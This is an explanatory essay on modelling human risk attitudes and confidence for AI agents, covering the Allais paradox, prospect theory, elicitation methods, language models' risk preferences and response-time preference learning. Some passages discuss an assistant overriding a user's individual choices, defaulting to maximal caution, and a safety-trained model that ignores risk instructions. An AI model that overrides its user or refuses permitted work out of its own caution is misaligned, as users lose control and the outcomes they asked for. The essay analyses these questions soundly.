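In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that pose a problem for expected utility theory. They are easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

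| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | nothing | $5 million |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. No assignment of utilities to the prizes fits both answers. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of $v$. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B only if

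$$1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, \quad\text{so}\quad v < 1.1$$

and prefers D to C only if

$$0.10v > 0.11, \quad\text{so}\quad v > 1.1$$

In the table, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option a person picks in a pair. Without that column, A is identical to C and B to D. The contradiction arises because people's answers still depend on what those 89 tickets pay. When the tickets pay $1 million, people refuse to give up a certain $1 million for a chance of $5 million. When the tickets pay nothing, a person will probably win nothing with either option, and the larger prize looks worth the extra risk.

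### Three formal models

The oldest way to represent risk aversion is to keep expected utility and curve the utility function. A person with square-root utility, for example, turns down many gambles that would make money on average. This explains much ordinary caution about money, but not the Allais choices, because the derivation above holds for any utilities. It also does not easily explain why some people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, since buying insurance suggests a utility curve that flattens as wealth rises and buying lottery tickets suggests one that steepens.

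Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate a further objection with a third diner, Tate, who doesn't mind risk but dislikes the food at the fashionable restaurant. A model with only utilities may represent Kate and Tate identically, since both book the other place. But if the fashionable restaurant started taking reservations, Kate would go and Tate wouldn't.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility adds a separate term for risk. List the outcomes of a gamble from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$. The person is sure of getting at least the worst, and each better outcome adds an improvement that they have some probability of reaching. A function $r$ adjusts these probabilities:

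$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } x_i)\big)\,\big[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big]$$

If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, the person gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case, and so is risk-averse. Suppose a bet on a fair coin toss either wins 200 or loses 100, and utility is linear in money. The bet's expected value is 50, but its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the person refuses it. Squaring the probabilities values the bet as if it would be run twice and only the worse result would count.

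This model allows the common answers to Allais. With $r(p) = p^2$, a person prefers A to B if $v$ is below 2.99 and D to C if $v$ is above 1.21, so any value in between fits both preferences. In each pair, choosing the riskier option lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point. The drop from 100 to 99 per cent carries more than nine times as much weight as the drop from 11 to 10 per cent.

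Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, aims to describe how people actually choose, whether or not they are right to. People in this theory judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and not by their total wealth. The value of a gamble is

$$V = \sum_i w(p_i)\,v(x_i), \qquad v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{for gains} \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

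where $w$ is a function that distorts probabilities. The exponents control how quickly extra gains and losses stop mattering, and λ is the strength of loss aversion. In the experiment by Williams, a 65 per cent chance of winning 100 just made up for a 35 per cent chance of losing it. If the exponents are equal and people don't distort the probabilities, λ is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. The subjects also treated a certain loss of 100 as no worse than an 80 per cent chance of losing 200, although the gamble loses 160 on average. So they were cautious when they could win something and took risks to escape a certain loss.

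Wording can therefore change a person's apparent attitude to risk by moving the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain programme, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

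None of these models clearly describes people best. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, some experiments favour prospect theory and others favour models that, like Buchak's, weight outcomes by their rank. Different models seem to fit different people, even in the same task. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore advise developers not to build any one theory into an agent as the truth about its user. A fitted model can still predict well in a narrow setting, as Ellis and Huang's did for choices between lotteries.

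### What simple bets cannot show

Choosing the wrong model of a person can do harm even if the model has fitted every choice so far. Suppose Ana has square-root utility and weights outcomes by their probabilities, while Beth has linear utility and gives a probability $p$ the weight $p^2$. An agent has watched both of them choose among bets that pay $x$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Both consider each bet worth a certain $p^2x$, so they make the same choices. Someone with linear utility who mistook every probability for its square would make those choices too.

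| Bet | Worth to Ana | Worth to Beth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $25 | $25 |
| 80% chance of $50, otherwise nothing | $32 | $32 |
| 10% chance of $1,000, otherwise nothing | $10 | $10 |
| Even chance of $100 or $36 | $64 | $52 |

Ana and Beth value the last bet differently. It pays either $100 or $36. Ana's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, which is the utility of $64. Beth starts from the guaranteed $36 and adds a quarter of the remaining $64, so she values the bet at $52. If someone offers $58 for the bet, Ana should keep it and Beth should sell.

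An agent that has seen only simple bets may have predicted Beth's choices perfectly with Ana's model, and would then turn down the $58 on her behalf. More bets of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because Ana's model would predict those correctly too. Many decisions outside the laboratory resemble the last bet more than the others, since a bad investment usually returns something. Before acting on such decisions, the agent should check whether the models that fit the past choices also make the same prediction about the new case. If they don't, it could find out whether the person decides like Ana or like Beth by asking a single question about the $58.

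That question would not distinguish Beth from the woman who mistakes every probability for its square, because both would value the last bet at $52 and sell it. If they were asked to state the odds, only Beth would get them right. An agent that knew the true odds should keep the bet for the other woman, because it is worth $68 on average and she has no objection to risk.

### Measuring a person's attitude

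The simplest way to elicit people's risk attitudes is to ask them. Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans, who rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In a review of elicitation methods, Clatterbuck and colleagues report that such general ratings estimate people's overall attitude fairly reliably and predict their choices in experiments with real money. The survey also asked about particular areas, such as driving, health and finance. Answers for different areas correlated at about 0.5, and a single common factor accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation. A general rating is therefore useful, but the same person may take more risk in one area than in another, for example by arriving at the airport at the last minute but being very careful with a pension.

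Price lists give a finer measure. In the best-known one, by Holt and Laury (2002), each of ten rows offers a safe option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is 10 per cent in the first row and rises by 10 percentage points with each row. The safe option has the higher average payoff in the first four rows, so a risk-neutral person picks it four times and then switches. People who switch later are risk-averse. Across Holt and Laury's conditions, 56 to 81 per cent of subjects were risk-averse, 13 to 29 per cent risk-neutral and 6 to 15 per cent risk-seeking.

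The same design can suit a particular job. A travel assistant could offer one trip that takes 14 or 16 hours and another that takes 8 or 20, each with a 40 per cent chance of the shorter time. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who chooses the first is probably avoiding risk. But a price list produces only a count of safe choices. Ana and Beth would both choose Holt and Laury's safe option in the first six rows and then switch, so they would get the same score.

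Random pairs of lotteries are easier to answer than a full list, because the person only says which of two bets they prefer. But a researcher has to fit a statistical model to the answers to estimate the person's risk attitude. In another short method, people make a single choice from a range. Dohmen and colleagues asked people how much of a €100,000 prize they would put into an asset that was equally likely to double or halve in value. Each euro invested returns €1.25 on average, so a risk-neutral person would invest everything.

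All these choices may be hypothetical, and people are poor at imagining how they will feel about real money. Holt and Laury's subjects were more cautious when the payoffs were real, especially when they were large. An assistant that asks hypothetical questions during setup may therefore underestimate the user's caution. It could instead observe the user's real decisions, for example in a trading app. But the app's records may not show which alternatives she considered, so the assistant may conclude that she rejected a share she never noticed.

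Different methods of measuring risk attitude can rank the same people differently from most to least cautious, which is a separate issue from whether people give the same answers when retested. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore recommend a coarse approach in which the assistant asks for the 0-to-10 rating, assigns the user to one of five classes, and then adjusts its behaviour separately in each area of life. For international flights, the most cautious class would reach the airport six hours early and the boldest one hour early.

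### Errors that look like attitudes

Mistakes in answering can also look like a risk attitude. Someone who doesn't understand Holt and Laury's list and answers at random will choose the safe option about five times, one more than a risk-neutral person would, so the score suggests mild risk aversion. Answering only some rows at random also pulls scores toward five. A risk-neutral person who answers half the rows at random averages 4.5 safe choices and seems more cautious than she is, while a cautious person who would otherwise choose the safe option seven times averages six and seems bolder than she is.

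This problem may explain a long-running disagreement in which some studies found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk-averse and others found that they were less so. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible link between ability and risk aversion. The apparent links came from tasks in which errors resembled a particular risk attitude. Random answers look risk-seeking in most tasks and risk-averse in some, so researchers can mistake confusion for a preference.

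Price lists may be among those tasks. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students make risky choices before and after 24 practice rounds, in which they rolled dice and recorded what they would have won. Students who made recording errors while practising with price lists tended to make more risk-averse choices. The researchers found no such pattern when students picked one gamble from a range. The study is small, and students who found the lists confusing may have become genuinely more careful. Either way, an assistant that treated their answers as their true preferences could invest too cautiously for them in situations they understood.

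The last row of Holt and Laury's list can reveal some mistakes. Both options in that row pay their higher prize for certain, so the choice is between $2.00 and $3.85. Anyone who takes the $2.00 has made a mistake, and an assistant should put less trust in the rest of their answers.

### The agent as proxy or as tool

Once an agent has a reasonable estimate of its user's risk attitude, it can act as either the proxy or the off-the-shelf tool that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe. A proxy copies the user's attitude as closely as it can. The developers of an off-the-shelf tool set its attitude themselves or let users choose from a small range.

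The case for a proxy is strongest when other people treat the agent's actions as the user's own, as with emails sent in her name. She can also more readily accept responsibility for decisions she might have made herself. If she dislikes risk for its own sake, a proxy spares her that risk, even when a bolder agent would have earned her more. A cautious user also may not trust an agent that takes chances with her affairs, however good its average results.

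Copying a person's attitude to risk can be difficult, though. An investor may dislike short-term losses and also dread being poor in old age. Government bonds protect her from short-term losses, but decades of low returns make poverty in old age more likely. A proxy instructed to copy her attitude would still have to decide which fear to act on.

A tool avoids this difficulty because it is designed to achieve results, and users can compare the records of different tools before choosing one, much as investors compare funds. A proxy adjusted to one person has no comparable record. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that shows how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio with 30 per cent in shares would have reached about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent. An aggressive one with 80 per cent in shares would have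 reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44 per cent. Developers of AI travel agents could similarly publish how many flights each version misses and how long its users wait at airports.

Clatterbuck and colleagues favour tools overall, partly because current methods of measuring attitudes are too crude to copy a user's closely. Their proposal falls between the two models, since each user gets a version based on her rating, within limits that developers set. This seems a sensible compromise for bookings and investments. It is less satisfactory for an assistant that negotiates in someone's name, because a broad risk class might misrepresent that person.

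Buchak proposes that an agent that knows nothing about the user's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a car pool driver finds that the rear seat belts are broken. He needs all the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to stop for repairs and arrive late. The example is persuasive about injuries but less so about money. An overcautious agent can deprive a pension saver of decades of growth, even though no single decision looks harmful.

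### Is risk aversion irrational?

One objection to proxies is that risk aversion is irrational, so no agent should reproduce it. This objection does not apply to much ordinary caution. Ana maximises expected utility, and she can reasonably value her first $1,000 more than her tenth. The objection does apply to people like Beth, who give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, and to the majority who choose A and D in Allais's problem.

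Defenders of expected utility often argue from axioms that any rational preference should satisfy. One of these axioms applies to the table of tickets. If one of tickets 1 to 89 is drawn, it makes no difference whether the person chose A or B, so only the other 11 tickets should affect her choice. On those tickets, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. A person who answers the two questions differently has therefore let irrelevant tickets influence her.

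Buchak rejects the assumption that someone can judge a gamble ticket by ticket. Option A guarantees $1 million, and that guarantee is a feature of all 100 tickets together. In her view, people have to decide how much they value each outcome, how likely it is, and how far to trade a secure minimum for the chance of something better. Her theory allows several answers to that last question, while expected utility theory allows only one.

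A defender of expected utility can instead accept the common answers and redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $1 million may feel much worse than winning nothing on a long shot. If these two outcomes have different utilities, the common answers no longer contradict expected utility. But then the person who chooses A and D is rational, and an agent has good reason to take her regret into account.

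The other main argument is that maximizing expected utility gives better results in the long run. With linear utility and squared probabilities, Beth refuses a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. If she refuses it 100 times, she gives up an average gain of $5,000, when accepting every time would have given her less than a one in 1,000 chance of losing money overall. But by her own attitude to risk, she should accept the 100 tosses if she considers them as one gamble, because its risk-weighted value is about $4,150. The example is a good reason to judge repeated risks together, but it doesn't show that caution is a mistake in one-time decisions, such as whether to have a dangerous operation.

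The difference between single and repeated risks matters in practice for an AI agent. Suppose Beth's shopping assistant copies her caution at every purchase and buys an extended warranty for each appliance. Over several years the warranties may cost far more than the repairs, and Beth might agree that this was foolish if she saw the total. An assistant that handles all her purchases can consider them together more easily than she can. If it did, it would reproduce her attitude to risk while departing from many of her individual choices.

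The case for overriding a user is stronger when she has misjudged the odds or responded only to the wording, because her choice then doesn't express a settled view about how much risk to take.

### The risk attitudes of language models

Most current agents run on language models, so a proxy needs a model that can adopt someone else's attitude to risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested two small models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, on 400 invented people. Another model had written a short biography of each person. The group had equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers in each of four age groups from 20 to 60.

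On simple questions, the models did what the researchers expected. When classifying each person's attitude, Llama called 44 per cent of the men risk-loving but only 4 per cent of the women. When it divided $10 between shares and government bonds, it put $6.51 in shares for people in their twenties and $4.31 for those in their fifties. Earlier studies also found that women and older people are more cautious on average.

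The size of the differences is less reassuring. Llama classified 94.5 per cent of the 200 women as risk-averse and OLMo 90 per cent, which looks more like stereotyping than individual assessment. The biographies described invented people, so there were no real attitudes to compare the answers with. A real woman who enjoys risk could easily get an agent that treats her as risk-averse.

The researchers then asked the models harder questions, having them compare gambles with sure sums on each person's behalf. When they fitted prospect theory to the answers, they no longer found significant variation by age or gender. Llama's loss-aversion parameter, λ, averaged about 0.5, which means that it gave losses less weight than gains, whereas people usually give losses more.

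Liu, Yang and Tam then trained the models on pairs of statements, one that suited each person's risk attitude and one that did not. They report better results on complex tasks. However, the training labels came from the same kind of simple classification in which nearly all the women had come out risk-averse. A model could match these labels better while learning the stereotype more thoroughly. Ellis and Huang's agents, by contrast, were based on real people's choices.

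A model's default attitude also matters, particularly when the user gives no instructions about risk. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five tasks, each 100 times. The models varied widely. On a 0-to-10 question about willingness to take risks, Baichuan2-7B-Chat averaged 0 and Zephyr-7B-Beta averaged 8.11. Models that took more risk than others with small sums mostly still did so when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100.

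Models with better safety ratings tended to be more cautious, but ratings accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in answers to that question. To test whether safety training causes caution, Ouyang and colleagues trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies. The largest changes came in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which had started with few safeguards.

| Task | Mistral before training | Mistral after training |
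|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars out of 10 staked on a favourable gamble | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles, from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Investment in shares instead of bonds, from 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The favourable gamble had a 67 per cent chance of losing the stake and a 33 per cent chance of winning two and a half times as much, an average gain of about 15 cents per dollar. A risk-neutral investor would have staked all $10.

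The training also made Mistral less responsive to instructions about risk. Before training, the model staked $8.16 on this gamble when told to be risk-loving and $1.78 when told to be risk-averse. Afterwards it staked nothing in either case. This is a worse fault in a proxy than a cautious default, because the user can't correct it by asking. But a version of Mistral trained only on harmless replies still followed the instructions, staking $9.00 and $0.10.

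The fully trained model staked nothing regardless of its instructions, but it may have become less able to do the task rather than cautious in any useful sense. Its score on a test of recognising sentiment also fell from 70 to 17 per cent, though its score on an intelligence test changed little. When the researchers had it forecast companies' investment from transcripts of calls with investors, its average forecast was almost exactly "no change", and its forecasts no longer reliably predicted what the companies did.

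The other models in this test were Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. Across all five, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent. The estimate uses hundreds of answers per model but only five changes in ethics score, and Mistral's was among the largest. GPT-4o's risk attitude hardly changed. It already answered over 90 per cent of the ethics questions correctly, so the extra training had little room to raise its score, and the result can't show whether OpenAI's original training had made it more cautious.

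The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that safety training can make some models more cautious. It doesn't establish that today's most capable assistants are too cautious. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless told otherwise, which suggests that some may be bolder than their users. Ouyang and colleagues found large differences between models of the same family. If a cautious user has found instructions that suit her, the same instructions could produce a riskier portfolio after a routine update.

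## Confidence in one's own judgment

Metacognitive confidence is a person's estimate of how likely their judgment is to be right, or to stay the same if they were asked again. It is one of the 19 attributes Mainali and Weber list, and it can lead to different decisions even between people with the same attitude to risk. Suppose two investors both forecast a profit on a share, and both would accept a one-in-four chance of losing money on it. If only one of them trusts her forecasts, only she will buy. Standard RLHF loses this information because it records which response a rater chose but not how sure the rater was.

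### Calibration and sensitivity

A person's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often they are right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers they give with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews measures of both. A common measure of sensitivity is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

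Suppose three people each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| Person | Stated confidence | Calibration | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 80% on every question | Perfect | 0.5 |
| Dev | 100% on his 80 right answers, 99% on his 20 wrong ones | Poor | 1 |
| Ella | 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 65% on 40 questions (26 right) | Perfect | 0.69 |

Dev's pattern comes from an example in Servajean and Servajean (2026), *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. He is very overconfident about his wrong answers, yet an assistant that knew his habit could identify all of them. Carla is perfectly calibrated, but nothing she says would help the assistant find her mistakes. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point to a similar asymmetry in AI systems. Developers can often correct poor calibration after training, but they usually have to change the training or the design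 to improve sensitivity.

A person's AUC also depends on how hard the questions are, since people who find a task easy have more information for judging their own answers. Psychologists therefore compare d′, which measures how well someone tells the possible answers apart, with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce that person's confidence ratings. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1, the person's ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with half the person's ability at the task. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is useful for measuring metacognition as a lasting trait, although Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has challenged the claim that it is independent of ability.

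### Confidence about a preference

All these measures require a right answer. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia can check an atlas, but someone who is 90 per cent sure that she prefers the flat by the park to the flat by the station has nothing to look up. The most testable meaning of her confidence is that she would choose the park flat again nine times out of ten. She is then well calibrated if she repeats about 90 per cent of the choices she makes with that confidence.

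Repeating a choice does not make it a deep preference. A man may correctly predict that he would order another drink if the waiter came back, and still wish on reflection that he wouldn't. Confidence also differs from strength of preference. Someone can be certain that she slightly prefers tea, and a patient can care a great deal which of two operations he has but be unsure which he wants. Low confidence may even mean that the person has no view on the matter and the answer is a non-attitude.

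Steyvers and Peters describe a theory in which people feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another. If so, confidence should help predict whether people will repeat a choice, because similar considerations will probably come to mind next time. It may be worse at predicting whether they are right, since someone whose thoughts all rest on one false belief will also feel certain.

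A language model's stated confidence can predict whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a user or replaced it with "I don't know". In four models without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.68. It usually predicted the later decision better, by a median of 0.13 for ratings on a labelled scale. Kumaran found the same pattern in four reasoning models. These results are a reason to check separately whether people's confidence tracks accuracy and whether it tracks persistence, though they are not evidence about people.

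### Weighting, asking and deferring

Confidence could enter alignment by giving some feedback more weight. Suppose ten raters judge which of two answers to a factual question is correct. Six favour A at 55 per cent confidence, and four favour B at 95 per cent. A majority vote picks A. If the raters judge independently, and A and B were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds implied by each rater's confidence, which is the same as adding their logarithms:

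$$A:\; 6\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 1.2 \qquad\qquad B:\; 4\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 11.8$$

B is favoured at odds of about 39,000 to 1. But if the four are right only 55 per cent of the time, they contribute 0.8 instead of 11.8, and A is favoured at odds of about 3 to 2. Accepting their confidence as accurate would then make B seem nearly certain when the evidence modestly favours A.

Milder overconfidence affects the verdict less than it affects how certain the verdict appears. B should win as long as the four are right more than about 57 per cent of the time. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, the correct odds for B are about 9 to 1. Dependence between raters has a similar effect. If all four relied on the same article, they should count as roughly one rater and together contribute about 2.9.

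This calculation does not work for tastes. If the ten raters are choosing the poem they like better, the four who are sure they prefer B provide no evidence that the other six are mistaken about preferring A. A developer who wants one score for each poem must decide how much each person's liking should count. How strongly each person likes a poem seems relevant to that decision, but how sure they are does not settle it.

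An assistant can also use confidence to decide when to ask. Let $p$ be the probability that the user would stand by her choice, $L$ the loss if the assistant acts on a choice she would have changed, and $c$ the cost of bothering her. If her reply would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)L > c$$

Suppose a traveller is 95 per cent sure she wants an aisle seat, and the wrong seat would be worth $10 less to her. A question from her AI assistant is then worth 50 cents to her on average, which is probably less than the nuisance of being asked. With $2,000 at stake on a non-refundable fare, the same confidence makes the question worth $100. If she is overconfident, the assistant will ask too rarely.

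Li and Steyvers derive the rule that a person should defer to an AI when its chance of being right, given the confidence it reports, is higher than her own. Suppose a user is right 70 per cent of the time on every kind of question, and knows it. She works with an AI that is also right 70 per cent of the time but has an AUC of 0.92. Under Li and Steyvers's model, she should accept about 636 of the AI's answers to 1,000 questions, and about 589 of those would be right. She would answer the other 364 herself and get about 254 right, for a total of about 843. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time but has an AUC of only 0.64 would bring her total to about 806.

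So the less accurate AI can be the better assistant, because she can tell from its confidence when to ignore it. The example assumes she does just as well on the questions that are hard for the AI. If the same questions are hard for both, she gains less. Li and Steyvers also had 110 people judge which colour of dot was most common in an animation, and report that they made better decisions when the AI's advice had higher sensitivity.

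### Response time instead of stated confidence

Raters need time and effort to state their confidence on every comparison. Software can record how long they take to answer without asking them anything. Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches a boundary on one side or the other. Let $u$ be the difference in utility between the options, and $a$ the distance to the boundary, which is how much evidence the person needs before deciding. Then

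$$P(\text{picks the preferred option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad E[\text{time}] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

The formula for the choice is again Bradley–Terry, with the utility difference multiplied by $2a$. The formula for time adds information that is often hard to see from choices alone.

| Boundary $a$ | Utility difference $u$ | Picks the preferred option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
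| 1 | 0 (no preference) | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 |

With a boundary of 1, two people with utility differences of 2 and 4 both pick the same option nearly every time, so an observer needs many choices to tell them apart. But the person with the stronger preference takes about half as long to choose. If a choice counts as 1 for one option and −1 for the other, dividing the average choice by the average time gives $u/a$, the strength of the preference relative to the boundary.

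*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) tested this ratio as a way to learn preferences quickly. In one of its examples, customers of an online shop skip nearly everything, but a slow skip suggests that the customer was tempted. The researchers fitted a diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times. They then simulated a system with limited time to find each participant's favourite option. In all three datasets, the system picked the wrong option less often when it used response times as well as choices. In separate tests on artificial data, response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. Because the simulations assume a diffusion model, they cannot show how well that model describes someone comparing two long answers from a chatbot.

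Response time might also help with the problem of the two poems. Suppose six raters prefer A with a utility difference of 0.9, four prefer B with a difference of 2, and everyone has a boundary of 1. A wins about 52 per cent of the comparisons, although the average utility difference favours B. A reward model trained on the choices alone would score A higher. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that weighting each choice by a function of its response time recovers the average preference, even if each anonymous rater answers only once. They tested this on artificial data and on a dataset of choices between sooner and later payments. Their method did as well as one that was given the boundary in advance, while the choice-only estimate stayed biased however much data was used.

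The proof assumes that all raters have the same boundary. If the four who prefer B had a boundary of 2, they would take about as long as people with a boundary of 1 and no preference, and the method could mistake their caution for indifference. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for this case. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that response times let a reward model adapt to new kinds of rater when choices alone do not, but its proof also fixes the boundary.

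In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) sort each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give the faster ones larger differences in score. This avoids comparing one rater's speed with another's. The method can also group comparisons by the difficulty of the text, since long answers take longer to read. In simulations where groups of raters worked at different speeds, it needed only 61 to 83 per cent as much data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The paper's test on language-model feedback, however, used agreement between annotators instead of response time. According to Echenique and colleagues, standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times. The evidence therefore supports collecting them, but doesn't yet show that they would improve a chatbot.

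### Matching an AI's confidence to the user's

A person who takes advice from an AI has to combine its confidence with her own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, tested whether people do this better when the two levels of confidence are aligned. They call the two aligned when an outcome never becomes less likely as the person and the AI both become more confident of it.

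Participants played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point, worth £0.12, and a wrong one lost a point.

The study recruited 703 people, but 302 only supplied data for adjusting the AI. The others formed four groups of about 100. Three groups had the same well-calibrated AI but saw different selections of cards. In the poorly aligned group, the selection was skewed towards black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's confidence implied, and towards red cards when it was less red. For any given AI confidence, people therefore tended to feel surer of red when red was less likely. Someone who sensibly leans towards red whenever their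 own confidence or the AI's confidence in red rises can't always make the best guess.

When participants' first guess was not the pile's majority colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to that colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group. When their first guess was already the majority colour, those in the better-aligned groups kept it one or two points less often.

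The 15-point difference is weaker evidence for adjusting AI systems than it looks, because the researchers had changed the cards people saw, not the AI. Only the fourth group tested an adjusted AI. This group saw the same selections of cards as the poorly aligned group, but the AI's confidence took theirs into account. The researchers had grouped earlier games by the player's confidence and the AI's, then replaced the AI's original figure with the actual share of red cards in similar games. People then ended on the majority colour about two percentage points more often, whether or not they had started there. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess was already the majority colour, but weak when it was not.

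In the game, people's initial confidence also helped predict whether they would keep their answer after hearing advice. Among players who saw the same AI confidence, those who were surer of red at the start were on average more likely to choose red in the end.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) used the card-game data to study how quickly someone could learn when to follow an AI. With perfect alignment, a user needs only one cut-off in the AI's confidence for each level of her own confidence. If she has four levels and the AI has ten, she can learn four cut-offs instead of a separate rule for each of the 40 combinations.

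The researchers ran learning algorithms on the card games and 15,063 judgments by 471 people about paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities, and incomes. Algorithms that used this structure generally lost less while learning than one that treated each combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the income task, where the outcome did not become steadily more likely as the AI's confidence rose. Because the learners were algorithms, the study shows that alignment makes the problem easier to learn, but it does not show that people would learn it faster.

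### Overconfidence and unequal influence

Steyvers and Peters report that people and language models both tend to be overconfident, and that feedback and reflection can reduce this in people. A developer could also test raters on questions with known answers and replace their stated confidence with their actual accuracy. In the example of the ten raters, this would replace 95 per cent with 55 per cent and restore A. But short tests are unreliable, because someone who is right 55 per cent of the time has a one-in-ten chance of getting at least eight out of ten. Steyvers and Peters also note that incentives matter, since apparent overconfidence or underconfidence may be a person's best strategy, depending on the consequences of different errors.

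Habits of expression could make the weights unfair as well as inaccurate. Suppose two groups of raters are both right 70 per cent of the time, but one usually states 90 per cent confidence and the other 65 per cent. Under log-odds weighting, two people from the first group would outvote seven from the second. If the habit came from upbringing or professional training, the reward model would favour one group's judgments for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Response times raise the same problem, because fast readers would appear more confident. A developer could compare each rater only with themselves, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, but would then ignore real differences in expertise.

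Another objection is that an AI's confidence influences the user's. In the card game, people's final guesses followed the AI's confidence as well as their own. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge over 50 rounds whether an AI's answers were correct. They estimate that participants initially treated an AI reporting 50 per cent confidence as about 65 per cent likely to be right. With feedback after every round, most learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44 per cent failed to learn the pattern.

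Users of real assistants rarely get such prompt feedback. Steyvers and Peters also report that language models tend not to express uncertainty, possibly because the people whose preferences shape their training dislike answers that contain it. This could become circular if users adopted a model's confidence and developers then gave their feedback more weight because it was confident. Developers can reduce the risk by recording users' confidence before showing them the AI's answer, as in the card game.

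### From facts to values

Nearly all the experiments on stated confidence use factual questions, about cards, dots, city photographs or quiz items, which have correct answers, so researchers can measure calibration and adjust for it. The response-time studies are more relevant to alignment because they deal with preferences, but choosing between a payment now and a larger one later is very different from judging whether a chatbot should help someone deceive a relative. None of these experiments tests confidence in moral or political values.

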